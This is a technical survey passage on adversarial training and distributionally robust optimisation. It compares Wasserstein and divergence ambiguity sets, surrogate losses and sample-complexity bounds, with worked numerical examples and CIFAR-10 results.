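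For a finite training set, the formula becomes a matching problem. Two samples are connected if they have different labels and are at most 2ε apart. A classifier must fail on at least one sample in each connected pair, because it can give only one label to their midpoint. The smallest number of failures equals the largest number of connected pairs that share no sample, by König's theorem for bipartite graphs. If that number is six in a set of 100 samples, the lowest adversarial training error is 6 per cent. If no samples are connected, it is zero.

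With more than two classes, considering pairs of samples is no longer enough. For example, suppose three samples of different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε. The adversary can bring any two together but not all three, because the centre is about 1.1ε from each corner. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the three samples, so its adversarial risk is 2/3. A classifier that chooses at random, with probability ½ for each of the two classes that can meet at a given place, has an adversarial risk of ½. The adversary can force this risk by splitting each sample's mass evenly between its two meeting places.

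In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) use random classifiers of this kind and a loss equal to the probability of a wrong answer. For any number of classes, the lowest adversarial risk then equals the value of a transport problem with one distribution per class. A robust classifier and an optimal attack exist under mild conditions on the cost. Kim and Kwon also prove central limit theorems for the adversarial risk. Under further conditions that include a unique solution, they show that the saddle points for the training data converge to the one for P as the sample grows.

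### Surrogate losses

The minimax theorem would be of limited use if it held only for the 0–1 loss, because training rarely uses that loss. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) credits Frank and Niles-Weed with a version for smooth surrogates such as the logistic loss. This version shows that minimising the adversarial surrogate risk can fail to minimise adversarial errors, even over all measurable classifiers and with unlimited data.

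In the example with two uniform classes, the optimal attack makes both classes equally likely between 0.9 and 1.1, so the best score there is zero. Suppose a model's scores are strongly negative below 0.9, strongly positive above 1.1, and almost zero in between. Its adversarial logistic risk is close to the optimum of 0.2 log 2, or 0.14, whatever the signs of the near-zero scores. The adversarial error rate is 10 per cent if those scores change sign once, but it doubles to 20 per cent if they alternate rapidly, because an attack can then move nearly every class 0 input above 0.8 to a point with a positive score and nearly every class 1 input below 1.2 to a point with a negative one.

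This can happen here because the best classifier is not unique. Any threshold between 0.9 and 1.1 has an adversarial error rate of 10 per cent. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) connects the reliability of convex surrogates to uniqueness in a suitable sense. According to *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025), the best classifier is unique in this sense exactly when, under some optimal attack, the region where both classes are equally likely has probability zero.

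### What changes for a neural network

A network of fixed size cannot represent every measurable function, so the minimax theorem fails in general. The adversarial risk of any network is still at least the value of the transport formula, because the formula minimises over a set of classifiers that includes the network. On the two uniform classes, for example, every network has an adversarial risk of at least 10 per cent. The best network's risk may be much higher than this lower limit, and the formula gives no upper limit on it. For a training set whose classes are well separated, the lower limit is zero and therefore uninformative.

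The order of moves can matter. For example, with a single sample at 0 and ε = 1, a learner might have only two models, one wrong only at −1 and the other wrong only at 1. Each has an adversarial risk of 1. If the adversary has to commit first, however, its best attack puts half the mass at −1 and half at 1, and either model then has a risk of ½, so there is no saddle point. If the learner can pick between the two models with equal probability, the order no longer matters, because the expected loss is at most ½ wherever the adversary moves the sample.

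*On Adversarial Robustness and the Use of Wasserstein Ascent-Descent Dynamics* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2023) uses a similar relaxation for networks with one hidden layer. It represents such a network by a distribution over its neurons' parameters and averages over that distribution to get the output. With squared loss, the risk is then convex in the learner's distribution. For any given network, the adversary's payoff is linear in its transport plan, so the game again has the convex-concave structure that minimax theorems require. The algorithm represents both sides by particles. Each training input has several movable copies, which move to increase the loss and gain weight where the loss is higher, while the neurons move to reduce it. The paper proves convergence to approximate saddle points in the limit of many particles and long running times, under regularity conditions.

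Those conditions leave out much of current practice. The payoff must be bounded and its gradients must change at a limited rate, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. The conditions also exclude the hard budget of adversarial training, because its cost function jumps from zero to infinity at ε. The theorem therefore applies to a penalised adversary like that of Sinha and colleagues. In a deep network, the output is no longer an average over the parameters of all layers at once, so the same approach requires a distribution over whole networks. The corresponding equilibrium is an ensemble, whereas ordinary adversarial training produces a single network. Kim and Kwon call the game over all measurable classifiers a "toy model" of adversarial training for similar reasons.

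## The view that the two kinds of robustness are different problems

Adversarial risk equals robust risk for one ambiguity set, the ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, but DRO is much broader. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a shop should order if it knows only the mean and variance of demand. His ambiguity set contains every distribution with those two moments. If we rescale demand to have mean 0 and variance 1, the distribution in this set that makes demand of at least 3 most likely puts 10 per cent of its mass at 3 and the rest at −1/3, which is not a slight alteration of the data.

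Those who regard distributional and adversarial robustness as different problems can also argue that the two coincide only when the set of allowed distributions is an ∞-Wasserstein ball, and that this case is hardly distributional. The adversary treats each input separately, so adversarial training is robust optimisation applied to one sample at a time. Robust optimisation guards against the worst value in a set and needs no probabilities.

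### Reweighting and new inputs

The difference is clearest for divergence sets, which do not seem to have a strong theoretical connection with adversarial training, according to *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020). *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* explains that this is because reweighting the samples creates no new inputs.

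Worst-case error under reweighting and adversarial error can rank two classifiers in opposite order, and neither bounds the other. Suppose classifier A makes no errors on 100 samples, but every sample lies within ε of its decision boundary. Its worst-case error rate over any set of reweightings is zero, while its adversarial error rate is 100 per cent. Classifier B gets 10 samples wrong, and the other 90 lie more than ε from its boundary. Its adversarial error rate is 10 per cent, but its worst-case error rate over reweightings within a chi-square radius of 0.5 is 31 per cent.

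The KL set of Van Parys and colleagues, which has the empirical distribution as its first argument, does allow inputs that never occurred in the sample. But the divergence doesn't depend on how close a new input is to the sampled ones. The adversary can therefore place the new probability mass on the worst input in the whole space, and isn't limited to small changes to the sampled inputs.

Centring the set on a continuous P allows it to include distributions with new inputs, but KL divergence still ignores the distance between inputs. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions and every coordinate is shifted by 0.05. The KL divergence between the original and the shifted distribution is 1,000 · 0.05²/2 = 1.25. A KL ball large enough to include this small shift also includes P restricted to any event of probability 0.29 or more, since restricting P to an event of probability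 q gives a divergence of log(1/q). A classifier that errs on 29 per cent of the data therefore has a worst-case error rate of 100 per cent over this ball, even if no input lies near its decision boundary.

### Average movement and individual movement

Wasserstein balls with finite p do allow new inputs, but they limit how far mass moves on average, not how far each input moves. If no mass moves further than r, the average p-th power of the distance is at most r^p. The p-Wasserstein ball of radius r therefore contains the ∞-Wasserstein ball of the same radius. The balls grow as p falls, and the robust risk grows with them:

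adversarial risk ≤ robust risk for p = 3 ≤ robust risk for p = 2 ≤ robust risk for p = 1,

with all radii in units of distance. An upper bound on any of these robust risks also bounds the adversarial risk. This is why the penalised method of Sinha and colleagues can certify a model against an adversary with a hard budget.

The converse is false. The earlier classifier gets 5 per cent of the data wrong and has another 12 per cent within ε of its decision boundary, so its adversarial error rate is 17 per cent. Suppose the 12 per cent lie ε/2 from the boundary and the remaining 83 per cent lie 2ε from it. With p = 2 and radius ε, the adversary can move the data by a mean squared distance of at most ε². It leaves the existing errors where they are. Moving the 12 per cent across the boundary uses 0.12 · (1/2)² = 0.03 of this limit, in units of ε². The remaining 0.97 lets it move another 0.97/4,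 or about 24 per cent, of the data by 2ε. The worst-case error rate is therefore about 41 per cent. With p = 1 it is 64 per cent.

For bounded losses, a weaker converse holds if the two radii differ. In a p-Wasserstein ball of radius r, at most a share (r/ε)^p of the mass can move further than ε, since otherwise the average p-th power would exceed r^p. For a loss between 0 and M, this gives

robust risk at radius r ≤ adversarial risk at budget ε + M (r/ε)^p.

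The classifier with an adversarial error rate of 17 per cent at ε thus has a worst-case error rate of at most 18 per cent over a 2-Wasserstein ball of radius ε/10. Robustness to perturbations that are bounded for each input carries over to perturbations that are bounded only on average, but only if the average bound is much smaller.

In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) call the finite-p threat strictly stronger than the hard budget and credit the observation to Staib and Jegelka. An adversary with an average budget can perturb images near the decision boundary less and those further away more. This adversary can reach a strictly larger set of distributions, but the worst-case risk can be the same. For a linear loss with a slope of length 1, it equals the average loss plus r for every p.

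Whether the stronger threat is relevant depends on what limits the attacker. If a person must not notice any change, the limit applies to each image separately. A common limit for image classifiers is 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel. If this limit is instead averaged over images with p = 2, an adversary can concentrate the changes on 1 per cent of the images and alter their pixels by 80/255, nearly a third of the range. Such changes are easy to see, so these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. An average limit makes more sense for noise that varies between cases, or for a future population that differs from the present one by an unknown amount.

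### Linear regression between the two extremes

In linear regression, a single formula covers both an average and an individual limit. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study the squared loss when the adversary may change the inputs but not the outcomes. Write u_i for the residual of sample i, and b for the dual norm of the coefficients. Moving an input by a distance t changes the prediction by at most tb. For every p from 2 to ∞ they prove that

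robust risk = max of (1/n) Σ (|u_i| + t_i b)²,

where the maximum is over all budgets t_i ≥ 0 whose average p-th power is at most r^p. For p below 2 the robust risk is infinite.

In a general problem, the adversary may want to split one sample's mass and move the parts by different distances, as in the classification example above. Here it has no reason to. If it spends s = t^p on a sample, the loss becomes

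u² + 2|u| b s^(1/p) + b² s^(2/p),

which is concave in s when p is at least 2. Moving all of a sample's mass by the same distance is then at least as good as splitting it, so one budget per sample is enough.

With p = ∞, every sample gets the full budget r, and the formula gives the adversarial risk. With p = 2, expanding the square gives a term proportional to the average of |u_i| t_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is largest when the budgets are proportional to the residuals. The result is

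robust risk = (root mean square residual + rb)².

Minimising this is the same as minimising the expression in brackets. If the distance between inputs is the largest change in any coordinate, b is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the method is the square-root LASSO. Blanchet and colleagues had already derived that method from a Wasserstein ball.

Take two samples with residuals 1 and 3, b = 1 and r = 0.5:

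| Set | Budget for residual 1 | Budget for residual 3 | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| p = ∞ (adversarial training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.25 |
| p = 3 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 7.36 |
| p = 2 (square-root LASSO) | 0.22 | 0.67 | 7.49 |

The last row and the adversarial risk differ only in how they measure a typical residual. Each is the sum of the plain risk, r²b², and 2rb times the typical residual. Adversarial training uses the mean absolute residual, here 2, and p = 2 uses the root mean square, here √5. When the residuals are normally distributed, the first is about 0.8 times the second, so the two methods differ little, but a single outlier can widen the gap. If 99 residuals are 0 and one is 10, the plain risk is 1, and with the same b and r the adversarial risk is 1.35. The 2-Wasserstein risk is 2.25, because the adversary puts the whole perturbation on the outlier.

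### Properties of the whole family

Stefansson and colleagues show that several known properties of the square-root LASSO and of adversarial training hold for every p in between. For example, the user can set the radius without knowing the noise level. The ordinary LASSO adds a fixed multiple of the coefficients' norm to the average squared error, so a good multiple depends on how noisy the outcomes are. The robust methods multiply the norm by a typical residual, which rises with the noise, so a radius of order √(log d/n), where d is the number of inputs, works at any noise level.

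With such a radius and normal noise, the error is of order 1/√n for every p, with high probability. It improves to order 1/n if the true coefficients are sparse and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. The leading term of the 1/√n bound is 6r times the norm of the true coefficients times a typical noise value, which is the mean absolute noise for p = ∞ and the root mean square for p = 2. For a given radius and normal noise, these two bounds differ by about a fifth. Simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞ all followed the predicted rates.

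This is limited evidence against treating the members of the family as different problems. The bounds apply to the in-sample error, which compares the fitted and true predictions at the training inputs, and not to the risk on new inputs or the adversarial risk. They are also only upper limits, and Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the choice of p can change the error substantially.

The solutions also follow a common pattern at very large and very small radii. For a large enough radius, the best coefficients are all zero. When there are more inputs than samples and the data can be fitted exactly, a small enough radius gives the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. The threshold radius for exact fitting is the same for all p above 2 and usually higher for p = 2.

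Suppose two samples have inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and outcomes 1 and 3, and distance between inputs is Euclidean. Up to a radius of 0.53, every member of the family gives the coefficients (1, 3, 0), whatever the value of p. Beyond that radius, adversarial training moves gradually away from the exact fit and reaches zero coefficients at 0.79. The 2-Wasserstein method keeps the exact fit up to 0.71 and then drops straight to zero, so the two methods give different models at a radius of 0.6.

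### Soft constraints in adversarial training

For neural networks, the practical question is whether training on a larger set than the hard ball improves accuracy under the usual attacks. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, replaced the hard limit on perturbation size with a soft one. Their transport cost equals the distance up to ε and grows much faster beyond it, so an input can leave the ball if this raises the loss by more than it raises the transport penalty. Training updates the attacked inputs, the model and the penalty weight λ in turn. λ falls when the average transport cost of the attacked inputs is below ε, which lets the next attack move inputs further, and rises when the average is above ε. Sinha and colleagues had kept λ fixed, and Bui and colleagues could not get reasonable results from that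 method.

They tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. With a large network and the full test set, the soft constraint raised robust accuracy from 52.1 to 53.0 per cent for ordinary adversarial training, and from 53.8 to 54.5 per cent for TRADES, a variant that penalises the difference between predictions on clean and attacked images. With a smaller network the gains were 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, but those figures come from only 1,000 test images.

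These results are now dated, and some of the gain may come from a larger budget rather than a flexible one. By the end of training, 78 per cent of the pixels had moved slightly further than ε, though none had moved more than 1.1ε, and the average change was about 11 per cent larger than in ordinary adversarial training. A comparison with hard-ball training at 1.1ε would help to separate the two effects.

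The largest gains came on the MNIST digits, where the models were trained with a budget of 0.3. When the attack's budget rose to 0.4, the accuracy of TRADES fell to 0.6 per cent, while its soft version still reached 94.5 per cent. That attack used projected gradient ascent without the other components of AutoAttack, so the difference may overstate the improvement.

### Attacks and training with an average budget

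A 2-Wasserstein adversary is harder to simulate than a pointwise one because all the images share one budget. The 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues derives an approximately optimal attack for small budgets. The attack moves each image in proportion to the size of its loss gradient, so two images with gradients of size 1 and 3 move 0.45 and 1.34 times the radius. This is the same split as in the regression example, where the gradients are proportional to the residuals.

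They applied a multi-step version to the models in RobustBench, a public collection of classifiers trained to resist attack. With a budget of 8/255 per pixel, average accuracy was 57.7 per cent under AutoAttack and 45.5 per cent under the 2-Wasserstein attack. The 2-Wasserstein attack needed a special loss that ignores images the model already gets wrong. With the usual cross-entropy loss, accuracy under it was 61.3 per cent, higher than under AutoAttack even though the adversary had more freedom. Since the result depends on the choice of loss, the true worst-case accuracy may be below 45.5 per cent.

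This experiment measured existing models and trained none. Two years later, Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned five RobustBench networks against the 2-Wasserstein attack, for up to 20 passes through the original CIFAR-10 training images. To divide the shared budget between batches, they estimated the typical gradient from a tenth of the training set at every step, and gave batches with larger gradients a larger share. The accuracies before and after fine-tuning, in per cent, were:

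| Network's original training data | Clean images | Pointwise attack | 2-Wasserstein attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10 only (later method) | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Additional real images | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
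| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

After fine-tuning, all five networks were more accurate under the 2-Wasserstein attack and less accurate on clean images. Under the pointwise attack, accuracy rose for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone and fell for the three strongest. This fits the view that the two threats call for different training. But the three that lost accuracy had originally learned from far more images than the fine-tuning used, and more training on the small set could have made them worse under any attack. Each network was also compared with itself before fine-tuning, not with a copy given the same amount of ordinary adversarial training.

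Both attacks took only 20 steps. The original TRADES network has an accuracy of 57.1 per cent under the pointwise attack, but Bui and colleagues list 53.1 per cent for it under AutoAttack. That 4-point difference is larger than the 2.9-point gain from fine-tuning, so the gain under the pointwise attack needs confirmation with a stronger attack.

### Moving and reweighting at once

*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2023) combines the two kinds of ambiguity set. Its adversary first reweights the samples and then moves them, and the size of the change is the sum of a divergence for the first step and a transport cost for the second. Either step can be left out, so the combined set contains both the divergence set and the transport set of the same nominal radius.

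If the divergence is KL and the transport is limited to a hard ball of radius ε, each sample's weight is proportional to exp(adversarial loss/λ). An ordinary KL set uses the same formula with the clean loss. Suppose two samples have the same clean loss but adversarial losses of 1 and 2. With λ = 1, which corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.11, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The robust risk is then 1.73, compared with 1.5 for adversarial training. Training therefore concentrates on the samples most vulnerable to perturbation.

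Birrell and Ebrahimi added this reweighting to the soft constraints of Bui and colleagues, to TRADES and to a related method called MART. In the 2025 revision, they report improvements under AutoAttack of 1.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 per cent on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack results are better evidence than results from a 20-step attack would be. They also say that the reweighting adds little computation.

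Hu and colleagues' argument about divergence limits how this gain can be interpreted. With a hard ball and the 0–1 loss, the argument applies to adversarial errors as well as ordinary ones, so the reweighting cannot change which classifier is best. Any improvement in accuracy under a hard-budget attack must therefore come from how the weights affect training with a smooth loss.

Birrell and Ebrahimi also claim that pure transport sets cannot shift probability between widely separated groups of data. This is true if each input can move only a fixed distance smaller than the gap, but a p-Wasserstein set with finite p allows such shifts when its radius is large enough. Suppose a tenth of the data form a cluster at a distance of 10 from the rest. Raising the cluster's share to 15 per cent requires a 1-Wasserstein radius of 0.5, and at that radius the adversary could instead move every input by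 0.5. If the real inputs vary by only 0.03, such a set is useless as a model of small perturbations. The same change in proportions requires a chi-square radius of only 0.028. A set that combines the two can therefore allow a modest change in proportions and small perturbations without allowing large perturbations.

### How far a general transport cost reaches

Those who see a single problem can reply that the hard ball, the soft constraint and the p-Wasserstein ball differ only in their transport cost. *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* defines the cost of moving an input a distance t as zero if t ≤ ε and ψ(t − ε) if t > ε. If ψ is infinite for every positive argument, the adversary can't move any input further than ε, which gives the hard ball. If ε = 0 and ψ(t) = t^p, the set is a p-Wasserstein ball. Other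 choices give soft constraints. The paper also proves concentration bounds for such costs.

This common form lets us bound how much a soft constraint adds to the adversarial risk. Let ψ(t) = t², and let the average cost be at most ρ. Then inputs go beyond the ε-ball by at most √ρ on average. If the loss has slope at most L, the robust risk is at least the adversarial risk and exceeds it by at most L√ρ. This difference goes to zero as ρ does, so the two problems become the same in the limit. For L = 1 and ρ = 0.0001, the difference is at most 0.01.

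Even reweighting fits into a wider version of transport. Birrell and Ebrahimi describe a method in which the transport cost depends on both an input and a weight attached to it, so the adversary can change either. For φ-divergences, their own combined sets correspond to a particular cost of this kind. They doubt that the method can represent all the divergences they allow, since some depend nonlinearly on expectations.

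The reply works mathematically, since one duality formula covers a wide range of sets, but it is less convincing as a claim that the problems are the same. If the transport cost is general enough, almost any limit on how individual inputs may change can be written as a transport set, including limits that ordinary distances describe badly. For example, rotating an image by up to 10 degrees could have zero cost, and every other change infinite cost. The formula doesn't help the user choose among these costs, and a model trained for one has no guarantee under another unless the sets are nested.

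Even this framework leaves out some threats. An attacker may have to apply the same perturbation to every input, for instance by putting a sticker on a camera lens. Suppose two samples of different classes lie at −0.1 and 0.1, with the decision boundary at 0. An attacker who can move each sample separately by up to 0.2 can get both misclassified. If both samples must shift together by up to 0.2, the attacker can get only one misclassified, because the other moves away from the boundary. A transport ball that contains all the common shifts also contains the separate moves, so its robust risk is 1, a loose upper bound on the true worst case of ½.

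In other cases nobody can write down the cost. If an attacker composes an input from scratch, there is no original sample from which to measure a change. If the only limit is that a person must still recognise the object, the cost would have to reproduce human judgement of similarity for every pair of images. Pixel-wise distances are a crude substitute, because they rule out harmless changes, such as a small shift of the whole picture, while allowing others that a person would notice.

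## How many samples a fixed radius needs

The radius of an ambiguity set depends on what the set is meant to guard against. If it guards against overfitting, the radius accounts for the difference between the sample and P. That difference shrinks as data accumulate, so the radius can shrink too, as it does in the exact bounds for Wasserstein balls. If the set guards against attacks or a future shift, the radius describes how far an attacker or a changing population can move the distribution. More training data doesn't reduce this radius, because an attacker who can alter every pixel by 8/255 can still do so.

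With a fixed radius, the quantity of interest is the robust risk under P, the largest expected loss over a ball centred on P. The learner can only compute the robust risk on the sample, with the ball centred on the empirical distribution. The two must be close, so that a model that minimises the robust risk on the sample also nearly minimises it under P. It isn't enough for the robust risk on the sample to exceed the ordinary risk, since this happens easily at a large radius. The robust risk on the sample still has the usual sampling error. An adversarial error rate of 17 per cent on 100 samples has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points, the same as an ordinary error rate of 17 per cent.

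### Lee and Raginsky's bound

Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances*, studied this problem for p-Wasserstein balls with a fixed radius r, in units of distance. Their motivating case was a model trained on data from one distribution, P, and used on a nearby one, Q. If Q lies in the ball around P, the robust risk under P is at least the risk under Q. If the losses also have slope at most L, the robust risk exceeds the risk under Q by at most 2Lr.

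In their example, the training data are uniform between 0 and 1, but later inputs may lie anywhere up to 2. The first model always has a loss of 1. The second has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 10, from 1 upwards. ERM always selects the second model, because its loss on the training data is 0. With a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.02, the adversary's best strategy is to move the mass nearest to 1 up to 1. Moving a share m of the mass this way uses m²/2 of the radius, so the adversary can move a fifth of the mass, which gives the second model a robust risk of 2. The first model has a robust risk of 1, so it is the better choice.

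Given n samples, the robust method makes this choice if the adversary can push more than a tenth of the mass up to 1. With ten samples or fewer, that requires at least one sample within 0.2 of 1, which has probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. The robust method is therefore right 67 per cent of the time with five samples and 89 per cent with ten. With 100 samples it is almost always right.

For a general class of losses between 0 and M, with slope at most L, on a space of diameter D, Lee and Raginsky bound how much the trained model's robust risk exceeds the lowest possible one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

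48 I/√n + 48 L Dᵖ/(r^(p−1) √n) + 3M √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

where I is again the entropy integral of the class. For p = 1 the radius drops out. For p = 2 the middle term grows like 1/r. If L and D equal 1, n = 10,000 and r = 0.1, the middle term is 0.48 for p = 1 and 4.8 for p = 2, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

The exponent on r comes from the dual multiplier λ, the adversary's penalty per unit of transport cost. Within a ball of radius r, the average loss can rise by at most Lr. At the optimum, λrᵖ is no larger than this increase, so λ is at most L/r^(p−1). A smaller radius therefore allows a larger λ, and the proof has to control the sampling error over all possible values of λ.

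Robust learning should not become harder as the radius shrinks, since at r = 0 it is ordinary learning. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) criticised an earlier version of the bound for going to infinity as r approaches 0. It also criticised a revised version, which no longer contained the radius but still did not reduce to the ordinary bound at r = 0. For small radii, Lee and Raginsky also give a simpler guarantee. If ERM selects a model with slope at most L, its excess robust risk is at most its ordinary excess risk plus Lr. With L = 1 and r = 0.1, this adds 0.1 at every sample size, whereas the middle term for p = 2 falls below 0.1 only when n exceeds 23 million.

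### A bound without the radius

Jeremiah Birrell and Xiaoxi Shen removed the dependence on the radius in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*. Their result covers the hard ball of adversarial training and soft versions of it, under these conditions:

- The inputs lie in a convex set, and the adversary cannot change labels.
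- Every loss in the class lies between 0 and B and has slope at most L in the input.
- At any level of resolution, finitely many losses approximate the whole class in the maximum norm.
- Moves of up to ε are free. Beyond ε, the transport cost is positive and eventually grows faster than any linear function, and it has an upper limit M wherever it is finite.

Let V be the lowest robust risk that any model in the class attains under P, and V_n the lowest robust risk on the sample. For every radius and every η > 0,

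V − V_n ≥ 2D_n + η has probability at most exp(−2nη²/B²),

and the same holds for V_n − V. The first direction limits how optimistic the sample can be, and the second how pessimistic. If the optimiser finds the minimum, the trained model's robust risk under P also exceeds V by less than 4D_n + η, except with probability at most exp(−nη²/(2B²)).

The radius ρ, measured in units of transport cost, cancels in the proof. The dual formula expresses the robust risk as the minimum over λ of λρ plus the average penalised loss. For any given λ, the term λρ is the same under P and on the sample, so only the sampling error of the penalised loss remains. This error has to stay small for all λ at once, and λ has no upper limit. But as λ grows, moving outside the ε-ball adds less to the penalised loss, which approaches the plain adversarial loss. If the cost beyond ε is the squared extra distance and L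 = 1, the two losses differ by at most 1/(4λ). All values of λ above 25 therefore give the same loss to within 0.01, and a finite grid covers the smaller values.

The term D_n measures the complexity of the class and shrinks like 1/√n. For the hard ball, λ plays no role, and D_n depends only on the original losses. If two models' losses never differ by more than u, their adversarial losses never differ by more than u either, so the attack cannot make the class richer in this sense. For a model with k parameters in a ball of radius 1, whose loss changes by at most K per unit of change in the parameters, Birrell and Shen obtain

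D_n ≤ 24 √(2KBk/n).

With K = B = 1 and ten parameters, 2D_n falls to 0.1 at about 4.6 million samples. Evaluating the integral behind the formula numerically lowers this to about a million. The required number of samples is proportional to the number of parameters, k, so a network with ten million parameters would need about a trillion.

Birrell and Shen prove a similar inequality for sets that combine reweighting and transport, though only for classification. For suitable costs, the error is of order 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor, but the constants can be much larger. With a KL divergence, one error term contains the factor e^M/p₀, where p₀ is a number below the probability of the rarest class. The 1/p₀ corresponds to an adversary who puts all the weight on a class that makes up a fraction p₀ of the data. If M = 1 and p₀ = 0.005, the factor is about 544. For a loss between 0 and 1, ruling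 out a fluctuation of 0.1 in this term with 95 per cent confidence then takes about 44 million samples.

### Limit theorems for the lowest adversarial risk

Concentration inequalities bound the sampling error but don't give its distribution. Kim and Kwon derive the distribution for the game in which the learner may choose any measurable classifier, including a randomised one. They penalise the adversary for transport instead of setting a fixed limit on it. The penalty must be strictly convex and grow faster than distance, as (distance/ε)ᵖ does when p is above 1.

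They exclude the hard ball because an arbitrarily small error in the data can then halve the lowest adversarial risk. In their example, three classes of equal size sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the two coordinates, and the budget is 1. The adversary can move all three classes to the origin, so every classifier is wrong at least two-thirds of the time. If the third point shifts slightly left, say to (−1.001, 0), the adversary can no longer bring it together with either of the others, and the lowest adversarial risk drops to one-third.

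Let V be the lowest penalised adversarial risk under P, and let V_n be the lowest on the sample. The first central limit theorem is that √n(V_n − E[V_n]) tends to a normal distribution, whose variance is that of the optimal classifier's penalised loss. If that loss has a standard deviation of 0.3, V_n fluctuates by about 0.003 at n = 10,000.

A confidence interval for V would need more, because V_n is biased. The average loss of any fixed classifier is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, but V_n is the lowest of these averages, so its expected value is at or below V. When the learner can choose any measurable classifier, the known bounds show only that this bias shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d), where d is the input dimension. For d > 2, that rate is slower than the 1/√n rate of the fluctuations.

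Kim and Kwon's second theorem removes the problem by adding random noise to the inputs, both in the sample and under P. If the noise density has more than d/2 integrable derivatives, the relevant functions become smooth enough for standard limit theory, and the sample value is asymptotically normal around the value under the smoothed P. The resulting interval is for the smoothed problem, whose distance from the original depends on the noise. Both theorems also require the optimal penalised loss to be unique, since otherwise the variance isn't well defined. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes with densities on connected regions, provided the optimal attack leaves some of the data unchanged.

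They also bound the excess penalised risk of the trained classifier by a constant times the 1-Wasserstein distance between P and the empirical distribution. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, this bound shrinks at the same slow rate as for coverage, n^(−1/d), or faster if the data lie on a lower-dimensional set.

This rate is slow, but without an adversary there would be no rate, because a learner who may choose any classifier can memorise the sample and answer arbitrarily everywhere else. The adversary prevents memorisation from working by moving each training input a tiny distance to where the answer is wrong. Each classifier's penalised loss therefore changes only gradually between neighbouring inputs, which makes learning possible.

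### A Gaussian example where robustness needs more data

Robust learning can need more data than ordinary learning, even though Birrell and Shen's bound for the hard ball is the same with and without an attack. An ordinary learner often needs far fewer samples than such bounds allow. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) gives an example of this.

In a simple version of Schmidt and colleagues' example, each of d features has a mean of 1 or −1 in the positive class and the opposite mean in the negative class. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). If the constant of proportionality is small enough, a single labelled sample gives a classifier with an ordinary error rate below 1 per cent. If an attacker can shift every feature by up to ε, where ε is at most ¼ but not too close to zero, on the order of ε²√d samples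 are enough for an adversarial error rate of 1 per cent. They also prove that no method can do well with fewer than about ε²√d/log d samples.

Suppose the data have d = 10,000 features and noise of standard deviation 5, and ε = 0.25. The learner multiplies each input by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier. With one sample, the error rate is below 0.01 per cent on clean inputs but about 50 per cent under attack. With three samples, the adversarial error rate falls to about 0.5 per cent. With a million features and noise of standard deviation 15.8, one sample is still enough for clean inputs, but getting the adversarial error rate below 1 per cent takes about 15.

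The weights from a single sample are mostly noise. This does little harm on a clean input, because the errors in the weights are unrelated to the input and mostly cancel. But the attacker can match the sign of every weight, so that all the errors add up. Shrinking these errors requires more samples.

In 2019, Carmon and colleagues showed that unlabelled inputs can close the gap in the same Gaussian model. The learner trains an ordinary classifier on the few labelled samples, uses it to label the rest, and then trains a robust classifier on both sets. In the example with 10,000 features, the first classifier's labels would be almost perfect.

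The gap also depends on the type of classifier. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second data model in which every feature is either 1 or −1. If ε is below 1, a classifier can undo the attack by rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values, so it needs no extra data to be robust. A linear classifier without the rounding step needs more data.

### Classes that need a rule from outside

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found a more extreme case of this dependence in 2019. They measured the richness of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way using two labels. In ordinary learning, if the VC dimension is finite, the learner can succeed by picking the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on the sample. Under attack, this rule can fail however large the sample is.

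Suppose there are 2m widely separated inputs, all with the same correct label. For every choice of m of them, the class contains a classifier that errs at one spot near each chosen input and nowhere else. No two classifiers err at the same spot, so the VC dimension is 1. The data are uniform over m of the inputs, and the classifier that errs near the other m makes no errors near any of these.

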